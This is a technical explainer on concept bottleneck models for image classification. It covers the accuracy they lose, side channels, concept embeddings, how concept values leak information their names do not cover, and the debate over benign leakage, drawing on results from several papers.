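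Accuracy comparisons do not isolate this loss, because a bottleneck with a complete concept list can also lose accuracy when its detector makes mistakes or its head cannot express the rule. Soft concept values can also hide the loss. If the detector outputs 0.8 for black wings on one gull and 0.9 on the other, the head can use that difference to tell them apart, even though it has nothing to do with wings.

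### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues compared their bottlenecks with two unrestricted networks. One learned only to predict the answer. The other, a multitask network, also learned to predict the concepts from its last layer, but it did not have to use those predictions to produce its answer.

| | Knees, error in severity (RMSE) | Birds, share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
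| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Unrestricted, no concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Unrestricted, multitask | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task. On the bird task, it reduced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other two training schemes. The multitask network is a better baseline for measuring the effect of the restriction itself, because it had the same concept labels as the bottlenecks. Compared with that network, the joint bird model is 3.7 points less accurate and the joint knee model does no worse.

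The knee concepts come close to defining the grade, so that list is nearly complete. Whether the bird list is complete depends on which labels are used. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues treat it as complete. After the majority vote, each species has a unique row of 112 values, so a head given the correct row could always identify the species. With these labels, the bottleneck loses accuracy on birds because of errors in detecting concepts, roughly four per photograph.

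The 112 attributes identify a species well when someone lists all its typical features, but much less well with the original labels, which record only what one crowdworker noticed in each photograph. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained several classifiers to name the species from these labels alone. The best of them, a small neural network, was right 37.5 percent of the time, while reported accuracies for bottleneck models are commonly above 70 percent.

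An image network could exceed the 37.5 percent, because the crowdworkers made mistakes and the network can detect degrees of a colour or shape that a yes/no label leaves out. But Saralajew and colleagues also built a strict bottleneck, which computes each concept value from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels and trains only on concept labels. A linear classifier given these concept values classified 43 percent of birds correctly when the concept labels came from the species table, and 25 percent when they came from individual photographs. Much of the accuracy of ordinary bird bottlenecks therefore probably comes from information that the visible attributes do not supply.

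### Later models against the same backbone

Measuring the accuracy lost to a concept bottleneck requires comparing it with an unrestricted network that uses the same backbone, because a new bottleneck can beat an old unrestricted network just by using a better one. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) compare models this way on four tasks in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*. Their model has two concept layers, one for broad categories such as "dog" and one for specific classes such as "Tibetan mastiff", and they train its two heads to agree.

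| Model | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Scenes (Places365) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, dense last layer | 70.1% | 76.7% | 48.6% | 76.1% |
| Unrestricted, sparse last layer | 58.3% | 76.0% | 38.5% | 74.4% |
| Label-free bottleneck, sparse head | 65.1% | 74.3% | 43.7% | 72.0% |
| Two-level bottleneck, sparse head | 69.5% | 75.4% | 47.6% | 75.5% |

The label-free model is 2.4 to 5.0 points less accurate than the dense network, and the two-level model is about 1 point less accurate. Both bottlenecks compare much better with a sparse layer on unnamed features, and they are clearly more accurate than it on CIFAR-100 and scenes. That comparison measures how well a model can classify from a few inputs. It doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using concepts, because the sparse layer is already less accurate than the dense network.

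The label-free model's small accuracy losses are weak evidence that its concept list is complete, because the model is linear from the backbone's features to the class scores, and such models are nearly as accurate when their concepts are meaningless words. Tapli and colleagues put a nonlinear step in the concept detector, and the accuracy loss was larger. On 100 ImageNet classes, their plain bottleneck reached 82.27 percent, compared with 91.30 percent for a linear classifier on the same ResNet-50 features. On scenes, the figures were 33.64 and 47.33 percent.

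The drop in accuracy also varies when the task stays the same. Tapli and colleagues repeated the ImageNet comparison with four backbones and four vision-language models that supply the concept scores. On the ResNet-50, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with scores from SigLIP and by 5.7 with scores from SAIL. On the strongest backbone, Perception Encoder, it lowered accuracy by 0.4 and 3.0 points. A developer cannot work out the drop from the list of concepts alone, because it also depends on how the vision-language model learned them.

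### Fewer training examples and different backgrounds

Concept labels can make up for a shortage of training images. On knee x-rays, the sequential bottleneck did about as well with a quarter of the data as the unrestricted network did with all of it. Each x-ray came with ten concept labels as well as a grade, so the bottleneck needed fewer images but not necessarily less labelling. Koh and colleagues point out that this can be worthwhile in medicine, where a new image may require an invasive procedure but a doctor already looking at one can easily add a few labels. On bird images, the gain was much smaller. The joint bottleneck was slightly more accurate than the unrestricted network when data was scarce, and the other two bottlenecks were less accurate at every training set size.

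Koh and colleagues also worked out a simple case in which the concepts are a linear function of the input plus noise, and the answer is a linear function of the concepts plus noise. With $k$ concepts, $d$ input numbers and a large training set,

$$\frac{\text{excess error of the independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of the unrestricted model}} \le \frac{k/d + \rho}{1 + \rho}$$

where excess error is the error beyond what noise makes unavoidable, and $\rho$ is the variance of the concept noise divided by that of the answer noise. Take 10 concepts and 1,000 input numbers. If the concept noise has a tenth of the variance of the answer noise, the ratio is at most 0.11/1.1, or 0.1. If the two variances are equal, it is at most about 0.5. A few clean concepts therefore help most when the answers are noisy. The result covers only complete lists, because it assumes that the answer depends on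 the input solely through the concepts.

A bottleneck can also improve accuracy when the test images differ from the training images. In the experiment with swapped backgrounds, the joint and independent bottlenecks each misclassified 48 percent of the birds, compared with 63 percent for the unrestricted network. All three did far worse than on ordinary photographs, but the bottlenecks had learned to rely less on the background than the unrestricted network had. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to have the same effect. A concept such as "standing in water" would make the bottleneck encode information about the background.

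### Adding the missing concepts

The most direct remedy is to add the missing concepts, such as the colour of the eye ring. Just making the list longer helps little. When Xie and colleagues gave the label-free model as many concepts as the two layers of their own model combined, its accuracy rose from 74.31 to 74.39 percent on birds and from 71.95 to 72.09 percent on ImageNet. They attribute the small gain to the sparse head, which uses only a few concepts per class however many are available.

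Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, search for concepts that fill a gap in the current list. They first train an opaque network, the teacher, on the features of a frozen backbone. The candidate concepts are features from a sparse autoencoder. In each round, Stammer and colleagues fit the teacher's outputs $Y_T$ as closely as possible with a weighted sum of the concepts chosen so far, and compute the part that the sum fails to match:

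$$R = Y_T - C_S W$$

The columns of $C_S$ hold the chosen concepts' values on every training image (plus a constant), and $W$ holds the fitted weights. A candidate whose values on the same images are $c_j$ gets the score

$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^\top R \rVert}{\lVert c_j \rVert}$$

A candidate scores high if its values align with what the current concepts miss. The best candidate joins the list, and the next round starts from the new remainder. To save work and find more specific concepts, Stammer and colleagues consider only candidates that are active in image regions that are important for the teacher's output but not yet for the bottleneck's.

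On six image tasks, the resulting bottlenecks' accuracy ranged from 1.1 points above the teacher's, for 102 kinds of flower, to 2.2 points below it, for skin lesions. Ten classes of everyday objects needed 34 concepts, and the skin lesions needed 447. The skin lesion model initially lost 12.4 points, with an autoencoder trained only on general images. Training the autoencoder further on the lesion images removed most of that loss, with the same task and backbone, so most of the loss came from missing concepts.

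High accuracy does not prove that the method picks good concepts. When Stammer and colleagues chose concepts from the same pool at random, the bottleneck came within 1.4 points of the teacher on five of the six tasks, though it used more concepts. On the sixth, skin lesions, it lost 11.7 points. The method also copies the teacher's shortcuts. If the teacher recognises a lesion by a ruler in the photograph, a "ruler" feature will get a high score.

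This approach takes the concepts from a network, and somebody has to name them afterwards, whereas in the original method an expert chooses them first. De Santis and colleagues see an advantage in this, because concepts that people fix in advance may predict the answer poorly or be impossible to learn from the data, and a network may have learned something that experts do not know. They cite a study that extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

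### Learning from an opaque teacher

Tapli and colleagues keep the concept list and change how the head learns. They train a linear classifier on the backbone's features, then train the bottleneck's head to match that classifier's outputs as well as the correct labels. This is called distillation. The extra term in the loss is, in its usual form,

$$\beta\, T^2\, \text{KL}\big(\text{softmax}(z / T) \,\big\|\, \text{softmax}(s / T)\big)$$

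where $z$ and $s$ are the class scores of the teacher and the bottleneck, KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the term. The temperature $T$ softens the probabilities. If the teacher's scores are 4 for Rottweiler and 2 for Doberman, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 at $T = 1$, and 0.73 and 0.27 at $T = 2$. A label says only "Rottweiler", but the softened probabilities also tell the head how much the image resembles a Doberman.

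Distillation raised accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes from 82.27 to 85.47 percent, closing about a third of the gap to the unrestricted classifier. On scenes, it raised accuracy from 33.64 to 35.44 percent, closing only 13 percent of the gap.

Distillation does not change the detector, so it can teach the head to make better use of the concept values but cannot add information to them. The method's main attraction is that its explanations contain no unnamed inputs. But the head may learn to use information in the values that the concept names do not describe, and Tapli and colleagues say that distilled models still need checking for this.

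### Side channels

A side channel gives the head the missing information without naming it. The simplest form is a residual connection, which adds a correction computed from the image to the score from the concepts:

$$s = b + \sum_k w_k \hat{c}_k + r(x)$$

For the two gulls, the concept terms are equal, so $r(x)$ determines the prediction. A reader can see that something other than the listed attributes made the difference, but not what it was. The correction may also duplicate information in the concepts. If a person sets "black wings" to 0, $r(x)$ can still reflect the black wings in the photograph, in which case the edit does not have its full effect.

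How much this matters depends on how often the side channel decides the answer. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure this by running a model in two modes. In the default mode, the head receives the image's concept values and its side-channel value $z$. In the bottleneck mode, it receives the same concept values, but the model averages its prediction over the side-channel values of the training images, so $z$ no longer depends on the image in question. If $y_x$ and $\bar{y}_x$ are the two predictions for image $x$, the Sidechannel Independence Score is

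$$\text{SIS} = P(y_x = \bar{y}_x)$$

A score of 0.6 means that removing the side channel's information changes 40 percent of the answers. With 1,000 test images, the standard bound that Debot and Marra use gives a 95 percent margin of about 4.3 percentage points, not the 2 points in their worked example. The score also needs a baseline. If a model ignores the concepts and answers "yes" for 80 percent of images, its bottleneck mode could score 0.8 by always answering "yes".

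Models that Debot and Marra trained only for accuracy had low scores, even when the concepts were sufficient and the head was flexible enough to use them. The usual loss rewards correct answers regardless of which path the information takes, so it does not discourage use of the side channel. Debot and Marra therefore add a penalty on the difference between the predictions of the two modes. They tested it on a model with a linear head that predicts whether a celebrity is young. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights belonged to unnamed side-channel units. Adding it shifted the largest weights to concepts such as gray hair and lowered accuracy only from 84.94 to 84.75 percent. The named concepts could therefore supply nearly everything the side channel had contributed.

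The penalty works less well when the head is too simple for the task. Debot and Marra also trained models to add two handwritten digits, with the digits as the concepts. The concepts determine the sum, but a single linear score cannot be high when two digits add up to 9 and low for every other total. Models with linear heads were accurate only when they depended fully on the side channel, which supplied combinations of concepts that the head could not compute. Models with deep heads could add the digits without the side channel, but nobody can read their rule. A readable head can therefore lead a model to rely on unreadable inputs, even when no concept is missing.

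### A vector for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues widen the concepts themselves. For each concept $i$, their concept embedding model computes two vectors from the image, $c_i^+$ for "present" and $c_i^-$ for "absent", and a probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present. The head receives the mixture

$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\, c_i^+ + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\, c_i^-$$

With 112 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, the head takes 1,792 numbers as input instead of 112. A person corrects a concept by setting $\hat{p}_i$ to 1 or 0, which passes one of the two vectors to the head in full. Training applies such corrections at random a quarter of the time so that the head learns to respond to them.

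On a synthetic task with an incomplete concept set, this design was up to 45 points more accurate than an ordinary bottleneck. On the celebrity task with six concepts, it was about 5 points more accurate than a network of the same size that had no concept labels. An alternative that adds unnamed units beside the concepts was also accurate, but correcting its concepts had little effect on its answers.

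The vectors can carry information missing from the concept list because the network computes them from the whole image. For example, the vector for "black wings" could encode the colour of the eye ring without changing the displayed probability for black wings. Debot and Marra therefore classify these vectors as a side channel.

Saralajew and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy on birds comes from the vectors. With species-level labels, the concept embedding model classified 76.9 percent of birds correctly and an ordinary joint bottleneck 72.6 percent. When a linear classifier read only the displayed concept probabilities, the two models were almost equal, at 69.7 and 69.0 percent. With per-image labels, the embedding model was 9 points more accurate overall, but its displayed probabilities alone gave an accuracy of 52.2 percent, compared with 57.2 percent for the ordinary model.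 The extra accuracy therefore came from the parts of the vectors that a reader does not see. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept refers to, the concept's displayed probability fell by only 0.034 on average, but the predicted species changed in 19 percent of cases.

The vectors also do not reliably replace a missing concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests this with artificial robots, where the missing concept is known. A classifier trained on robots with new types of feet could recover their foot shape from the concept vectors 99 percent of the time, but one trained on robots with familiar feet was only 30 to 90 percent accurate on the new ones. The vectors contained the information, but in a form that a head trained on familiar robots could make little use of. An incomplete concept list can also affect corrections. *In Defense of Information Leakage in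 Concept-based Models* (2026), which argues that some leakage is desirable, reports that several models respond to corrections when the list of bird concepts is complete but stop responding when it is incomplete.

### Whether there has to be a cost

The image determines the concept values, so no head that reads only those values can beat the best possible predictor that reads the image. With unlimited data, a bottleneck can therefore match an unrestricted model but not beat it. It matches one if the concept set is complete, the detector is accurate and the head can express the rule. With limited data, the bottleneck can be more accurate, as it was on the knee task.

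The size of the accuracy loss follows no such law. It fell from 12.4 points to 2.2 on skin lesions when the concept pool changed, and from 5.7 to 1.2 on ImageNet photographs when a different model scored the same concepts. De Santis nevertheless says in MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026) that "there is still a tradeoff between interpretability and accuracy", and that black-box models still outperform his. His models use about five concepts per prediction, so part of their accuracy loss comes from keeping the explanations short.

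A concept bottleneck should lose little or no accuracy when experts already define the answer by the listed concepts, as radiologists do with arthritis. With bird species or scenes, people recognise far more features than they list. If a bottleneck matches an unrestricted network's accuracy on these tasks, it is more likely that the missing information is reaching the output another way than that the list is complete.

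## How concept values leak information their names do not cover

Suppose two species of gull both have black wings, and a detector's value for "black wings" is 0.51 on photographs of the first species and 0.58 on photographs of the second. Both values mean "yes". But a linear head with a weight of 100 on this concept and a bias of -54.5 gives the first gull a score of -3.5 and the second a score of 3.5. These scores correspond to probabilities of 0.03 and 0.97 that the bird belongs to the second species, so the head tells the birds apart using a property they share. The difference between 0.51 and 0.58 might come from the colour of the ring around the eye, but a reader sees only a large weight on "black wings".

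Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a unit must contain information about a concept to predict it well, but can contain other information too. This is called leakage, and ordinary training does nothing to prevent it.

### Measuring leakage

Ragkousis and Parbhoo define leakage as the information about the answer $y$ that the soft values $\hat{c}$ add to the hard values $c$:

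$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

If the two gulls are equally common, knowing only that the bird has black wings leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its species. Knowing whether the value was 0.51 or 0.58 removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is 1 bit. Real detectors are less consistent. If the value were 0.58 for 80 percent of the second species and 20 percent of the first, and 0.51 otherwise, the leakage would be 0.28 bits.

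The measured leakage depends on whether $c$ stands for the true labels or for the detector's rounded values. Suppose a diagnosis depends only on whether the knee has a bone spur. The detector outputs 0.6 on half of the x-rays and 0.9 on the other half, and a spur is present in 60 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second. Both values round to "yes", but the difference between them helps predict the diagnosis. The leakage is therefore 0.09 bits when measured against the rounded values, even though the difference only expresses how likely a spur is, and zero when measured against the true labels.

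However, if the true concept labels determine the answer, $H(y \mid c)$ is 0 and the formula gives zero leakage for every possible model. This happens with the bird labels after the majority vote, so even a detector that only recognises the species would get a leakage score of zero.

The table below shows another case that the formula misses. The diagnosis applies when the joint space has narrowed on exactly one side of the knee, which a linear head cannot compute from correct yes/no values. But suppose a detector produces these soft values:

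| Narrowed on | Inner value | Outer value | Sum | Diagnosis applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |
| Inner side only | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.40 | Yes |
| Outer side only | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.40 | Yes |
| Both sides | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | No |

Every value rounds to the correct label, so concept accuracy is 100 percent. A linear head that adds the two values and subtracts 1.25 also gets every diagnosis right. Its positive weights suggest that narrowing on either side always makes the diagnosis more likely, which is false when the other side has narrowed too.

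Comparing each concept value separately with its label reveals the problem. There are two kinds of excess information to look for:

$$I(\hat{c}_i; y) > I(c_i; y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(\hat{c}_i; c_j) > I(c_i; c_j)$$

The first inequality describes leakage about the answer, and the second leakage about another concept. If the four cases in the table are equally common, knowing whether the inner side has narrowed gives no information about the diagnosis or the outer side. But the inner value alone (0.05, 0.45, 0.55 or 0.95) determines both, so it leaks 1 bit about the diagnosis and 1 bit about the outer side.

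Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn this distinction into two scores, the concepts-task leakage score (CTL) and the interconcept leakage score (ICL). They found that the scores strongly predict how models behave when people correct the models' concept values, and predict it better than earlier measures. They also found that concept embedding models, whose vectors are meant to carry extra information about the answer, also leak information about other concepts.

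With continuous values or vectors, researchers can only estimate these quantities. Debole and colleagues compare classifiers instead. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer, weakest first. For each number $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, they train one linear classifier on the true labels of the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the detector's values for the same concepts. If the second classifier has a higher F1 score, the detector's values contain information about the answer that the labels do not. The leakage score is the average of these gaps (counting negative gaps as zero), divided by the largest average possible. For example, if the F1 scores for three concepts are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 with the true labels and 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9 with the detector's values, the average gap is 0.18 out of a possible 0.33, so the leakage score is 0.55. The test can miss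 leakage when the detector is poor, because the detector's mistakes lower the second classifier's F1 score while the leaked information raises it.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo's method also shows where a model uses leaked information. They train a decision tree on the true yes/no concept labels, then let each leaf split further using the soft values of the concepts on the path to that leaf. All training images in a leaf have the same labels for those concepts, so any further split must use information beyond the labels. They keep the minimum number of images per leaf the same, so the tree does not grow just because of a looser limit.

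The drop in uncertainty after the split estimates the leakage. For example, a leaf might contain 50 photographs of each gull, and a split at 0.545 might produce one group with 48 of the first species and 12 of the second, and another with 2 and 38. The leakage is then

$$1 - (0.6 \times 0.72 + 0.4 \times 0.29) = 0.45 \text{ bits}$$

Ragkousis and Parbhoo keep these extra splits in the final model, so a reader can see which rules depend on the detector's confidence. Rules that need only yes/no values remain free of leakage.

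### Telling odd from even with "four" and "five"

Concept values can leak information even when the concepts have nothing to do with the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task was to decide whether a digit is odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all fours and fives from the training and test images, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concept labels were therefore "no" for every image, so a classifier using only the labels would have to guess.

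The detector was a small network with two hidden layers of 128 units, trained only on the concept labels. Mahinpei and colleagues then froze it and trained a second network of the same design to predict odd or even from the detector's two output probabilities. The second network was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For a balanced yes/no question, this accuracy requires at least 0.11 bits of information about the answer, all of which must be leakage because the labels contain none.

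A detector that always output 0 would have made no mistakes on these images, but the trained detector's outputs still varied with the image. Mahinpei and colleagues compared these outputs with the images' first principal component, the direction in which the images vary most. The outputs for "four" and "five" had correlations of -0.72 and -0.67 with that component, which is enough by itself to tell odd from even 86 percent of the time.

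Someone who saw only the 69 percent might conclude that resemblance to a four or a five helps predict whether a digit is odd. Mahinpei and colleagues describe the same mistake in medicine, where someone might infer that tremors and Parkinson's disease are strongly correlated in the data because a network's estimate of "increased tremors" predicts the disease well.

### What makes concept values leak

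The detector in the digit experiment leaked without ever training on the task, so leakage does not require joint training. But joint training encourages it. Suppose the detector outputs 0.99 for "black wings" on both gulls. The head then cannot distinguish them, and the usual classification loss is 0.69 per photograph. If the detector lowers its output to 0.95 on the first species, the concept loss on those photographs rises by only 0.04, and a head with a large enough weight can reduce the answer loss to almost nothing. This lowers the total loss even when the concept loss has a weight $\lambda$ of 1. With the value of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues chose for birds, the drop in answer loss is more than a thousand times the rise in weighted concept loss.

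Leakage also depends on whether the head receives probabilities or logits. The probabilities 0.95 and 0.99 differ by 0.04, but their logits, 2.94 and 4.60, differ by about 1.65. To assign each gull to the right species with a probability of 0.96, a linear head needs a weight of about 165 on the probability but only 4 on the logit. In a synthetic task with three concepts, Mahinpei and colleagues found that the true concept labels predicted the answer with 74.5 percent accuracy. A head trained on the detector's raw outputs reached 95.9 percent, and one trained on outputs squeezed between 0 and 1 reached 89.5 percent. A network without concepts reached 99.3 percent, so the raw outputs had lost very little of the information useful for the task.

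Leakage is especially useful to a model when the concept list is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The task was to predict whether at least two of them are positive. They gave a jointly trained bottleneck only two concepts, "$x$ is positive" and "$y$ is positive". When $x$ and $y$ have opposite signs, which happens half the time, the answer depends entirely on $z$. A model that uses only the two labels therefore can't exceed 75 percent accuracy, but the bottleneck exceeded 90 percent.

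Each of its two concept values contained some information about $z$. They predicted whether $z$ was positive with ROC-AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74, where 0.5 would mean no information. In a model with all three concepts, the values for $x$ and $y$ still had ROC-AUCs of 0.64 and 0.66 for $z$, so including the third concept reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it.

Adding an unnamed third unit to the two-concept model also reduced the leakage only partly, since the named values still had ROC-AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69 for $z$. The unnamed unit's ROC-AUC averaged 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 between training runs. Mahinpei and colleagues take this to mean that the unit does not reliably learn the missing concept. But the average understates how much it learned, because a ROC-AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, with the sign reversed.

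A deep head can increase leakage by exploiting small differences in irregular patterns that no single weight could use. Mahinpei and colleagues used a deep head for the odd and even digits, and a linear one might have done worse. But a head that is too simple for the correct rule can also encourage leakage, because joint training can then improve the answers by distorting the concept values, as in the example of the narrowed joint.

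### Hard values and independent training

Rounding the values before the head receives them prevents this leak for a single concept. Both gulls then have the value 1 for black wings, so the head cannot distinguish them. But a long list of yes/no values can still reveal a lot about an image. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with random concepts on images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. They defined each concept by taking a randomly weighted sum of the pixels and labelling the image "yes" if the sum fell below a random threshold. They then trained networks to tell odd from even using either these yes/no labels or a detector's soft estimates of them.

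| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Each yes/no value indicates which side of a boundary the image lies on. Ten of them can divide the images into up to 1,024 groups, and the head can learn which groups contain mostly even digits. All the pixel weights in this experiment were positive, so the concepts all largely measured the image's total brightness. With more varied concepts, the head would probably have been more accurate using yes/no values.

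Rounded values can also leak information through the detector's mistakes. If the detector wrongly outputs "no" for black wings whenever it detects the second gull's eye ring, the rounded value separates the species perfectly, so it contains 1 bit about the species that the true labels do not.

In independent training, the head trains only on the true concept labels, so it cannot learn that 0.51 and 0.58 indicate different gulls. The predicted concept values still contain the extra information, and after training the head still reacts to them if they are soft, but it has not learned to use that information. The detector for the odd and even digits would have been the same under independent training, but the head could not have learned anything from labels that were always "no".

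Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, go further and remove the trained head. They use GPT-4 to list the visible parts and features of each class and record the lists in a table of zeros and ones. A class's score is the sum of the detector's probabilities for the concepts on its list. If the lists for dogs and cats both contained only "head" and "tail", the two classes would always have equal scores, whereas a trained head could use small differences in the two probabilities to tell them apart.

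However, a fixed table cannot prevent leakage in the detector. Sun and colleagues label each training image only with concepts from the list for its true class, and they also train the detector on the class scores. As with VLG-CBM, a unit for a concept on only one class's list can then learn to detect that class instead of the concept, for example by giving "veil tail" a high value for every betta fish, whether or not such a tail is visible. The table then uses this value as if it measured only the concept.

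### Penalising extra information

Another approach is to measure extra information during training and add that measure to the loss. Two concept values can be uncorrelated and still reveal information about each other, so making them uncorrelated is not enough. If $v$ is equally likely to be -1, 0 or 1, then $v$ and $v^2$ have zero correlation, although $v$ determines $v^2$. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, a method that makes features uncorrelated and aligns some of them with named concepts, on the task of deciding whether a digit is less than 4. The features passed the method's own purity tests, yet each could still predict any of the three concepts "is a one", "is a two" and "is a three".

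Almudévar and colleagues penalise what a unit's value reveals about the image once the concept's true value is known:

$$\sum_i I(\hat{c}_i; x \mid c_i)$$

In the simplest case, where each value is a number plus random noise of fixed size, the penalty amounts to the squared distance between that number and one of two targets, one for images with the concept and the other for images without it. Since both gulls have black wings, the penalty pulls their values towards the same target, and the noise obscures whatever difference is left. A head can always tell 0.51 from 0.58 without noise, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would reduce its accuracy to 64 percent.

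If the concept list is incomplete, a penalty that reduces leakage has to make the model less accurate than a leaky one, because it removes information the leaky model used to make up for the missing concepts. Almudévar and colleagues find this drop in accuracy in their experiments.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises all the information that the concept layer keeps about the image, while preserving what it contains about the answer. The paper reports that this improves both accuracy and the reliability of corrections. The two results are compatible because the penalties remove different things. A difference in the "black wings" value that separates two gulls is information about the answer, so the objective favours keeping it. The penalty should be more effective against details that do not help with the task, such as the colour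 of the sky.

### The case against leakage

Leakage is harmless if people want only the model's answer. Objections to leakage concern how people use the concepts, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* groups these objections into claims about interpretation, intervention and safety.

The objection about interpretation is that readers misunderstand why the model gave its answer. They see "black wings" with a large weight and conclude that black wings distinguish the second gull, but both gulls have them. In the test with $x$, $y$ and $z$, all three signs matter equally to the correct answer, but the trained model made $x$ look more important than it is.

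Leakage can also make a correct intervention harmful. Suppose someone looks at the first gull, confirms that it has black wings, and replaces the value 0.51 with 1. The score rises from -3.5 to 45.5, and the model, which had classified the bird correctly, now assigns it to the second species with near certainty.

Leakage is a safety concern because the leaked information can include shortcuts, such as a ruler that appears mostly in photographs of malignant skin lesions. It can also become unreliable on unfamiliar images. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that current models fail to benefit properly from corrected concepts on images unlike their training data, which they call leakage poisoning. Even if a person corrects every named concept, the other information the model computed from the image still reaches the head.

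### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who helped develop concept embedding models, answers these objections in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. The paper argues that real concept lists are almost always incomplete, because labeling every relevant property is expensive and it is hard to know beforehand which properties will matter. With an incomplete list, a model without leakage loses accuracy, and few people will use a model that is much less accurate than the alternatives. Debole and colleagues use leakage as one measure of poor concept quality, but they also write that it is unclear whether models should always avoid it.

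Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes to distinguish benign leakage from the rest. Suppose the representation of each concept has two parts, a part $\bar{c}_i$ that changes when a person corrects the concept, and a remainder $r_i$ that does not. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

$$\text{Sufficiency:} \quad I(y; r \mid c) \approx I(y; x \mid c)$$

$$\text{Localization:} \quad I(y; \bar{c}_i \mid r_i, \hat{c}_{-i}) \approx I(y; c_i \mid c_{-i})$$

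$r$ stands for all the remainders, and the subscript $-i$ means every concept except $i$. Sufficiency requires the remainders to contain everything about the answer that the concept labels miss, such as the colour of the eye ring. Localization requires the correctable part of a concept to contribute as much information about the answer as the true concept would. If the remainders also record whether the wings are black, the correctable part of that concept adds no further information, and a head can ignore corrections to it without losing accuracy.

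The two conditions can conflict. For example, a third gull species might have white wings and an eye ring of its own colour. A remainder that records ring colour would satisfy sufficiency, but it would also identify all three species by itself. This would make the "black wings" part redundant, although wing colour would be informative to someone who had only the concept labels. When visible properties are strongly correlated, as they are among birds, it may be hard to supply the missing information without duplicating the concepts.

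To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the loss. During training, the model replaces every concept with its true value, leaves the remainders as they are, and computes the loss on the answer:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(c, r(x)),\, y\big)\big]$$

With the usual classification loss and a sufficiently flexible head, the lowest value this term can reach for given remainders is

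$$H(y \mid c, r) = H(y \mid c) - I(y; r \mid c)$$

The first quantity on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising the second, as sufficiency requires. In an ordinary bottleneck with one number per concept, nothing is left after the replacement, and the term becomes the loss for independent training of the head.

This derivation assumes that a correction changes only the concept's own part, so it cannot establish localization. Espinosa Zarlenga instead expects localization because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. If the true concept values are already available to the head, using them is simpler than learning a second copy in the remainders. This is a hypothesis, though the experiments give it some support.

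The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A hybrid model, trained with the new term, had 500 unnamed units alongside the 22 named ones, all feeding a linear head. It classified 73.3 percent of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6 percent for an independently trained bottleneck without unnamed units. The named concepts were about equally accurate in both, with average ROC-AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939. The hybrid also improved when people corrected its concepts, while similar hybrids trained without the term did not.

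These results show that leakage doesn't always make corrections useless, but corrections still fail in some leaky models. On a set of animal photographs with only 9 of 85 concepts, jointly trained bottlenecks with one number per concept became more accurate than independent ones when trained with the new term. Their accuracy then fell as people corrected the concepts, because each correction overwrote a number that also contained leaked information.

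On safety, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a serious concern but regards them as a problem of deep networks in general. Shortcuts do arise in deep networks generally, but a concept layer can make them harder to notice. For example, if a ruler in the image raises the value of "blue-whitish veil", its effect appears in the explanation as a medical finding.

### Five large weights and 500 small ones

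Espinosa Zarlenga argues that critics have not given a testable definition of "less interpretable", and compares weights as evidence. For each bird species, the paper lists the concepts with the five largest weights in the hybrid's head and in the non-leaky model's head. On average, the two lists share 4.31 concepts. Two non-leaky models with different random starting weights share 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the new term shares only 2.01 with the non-leaky model.

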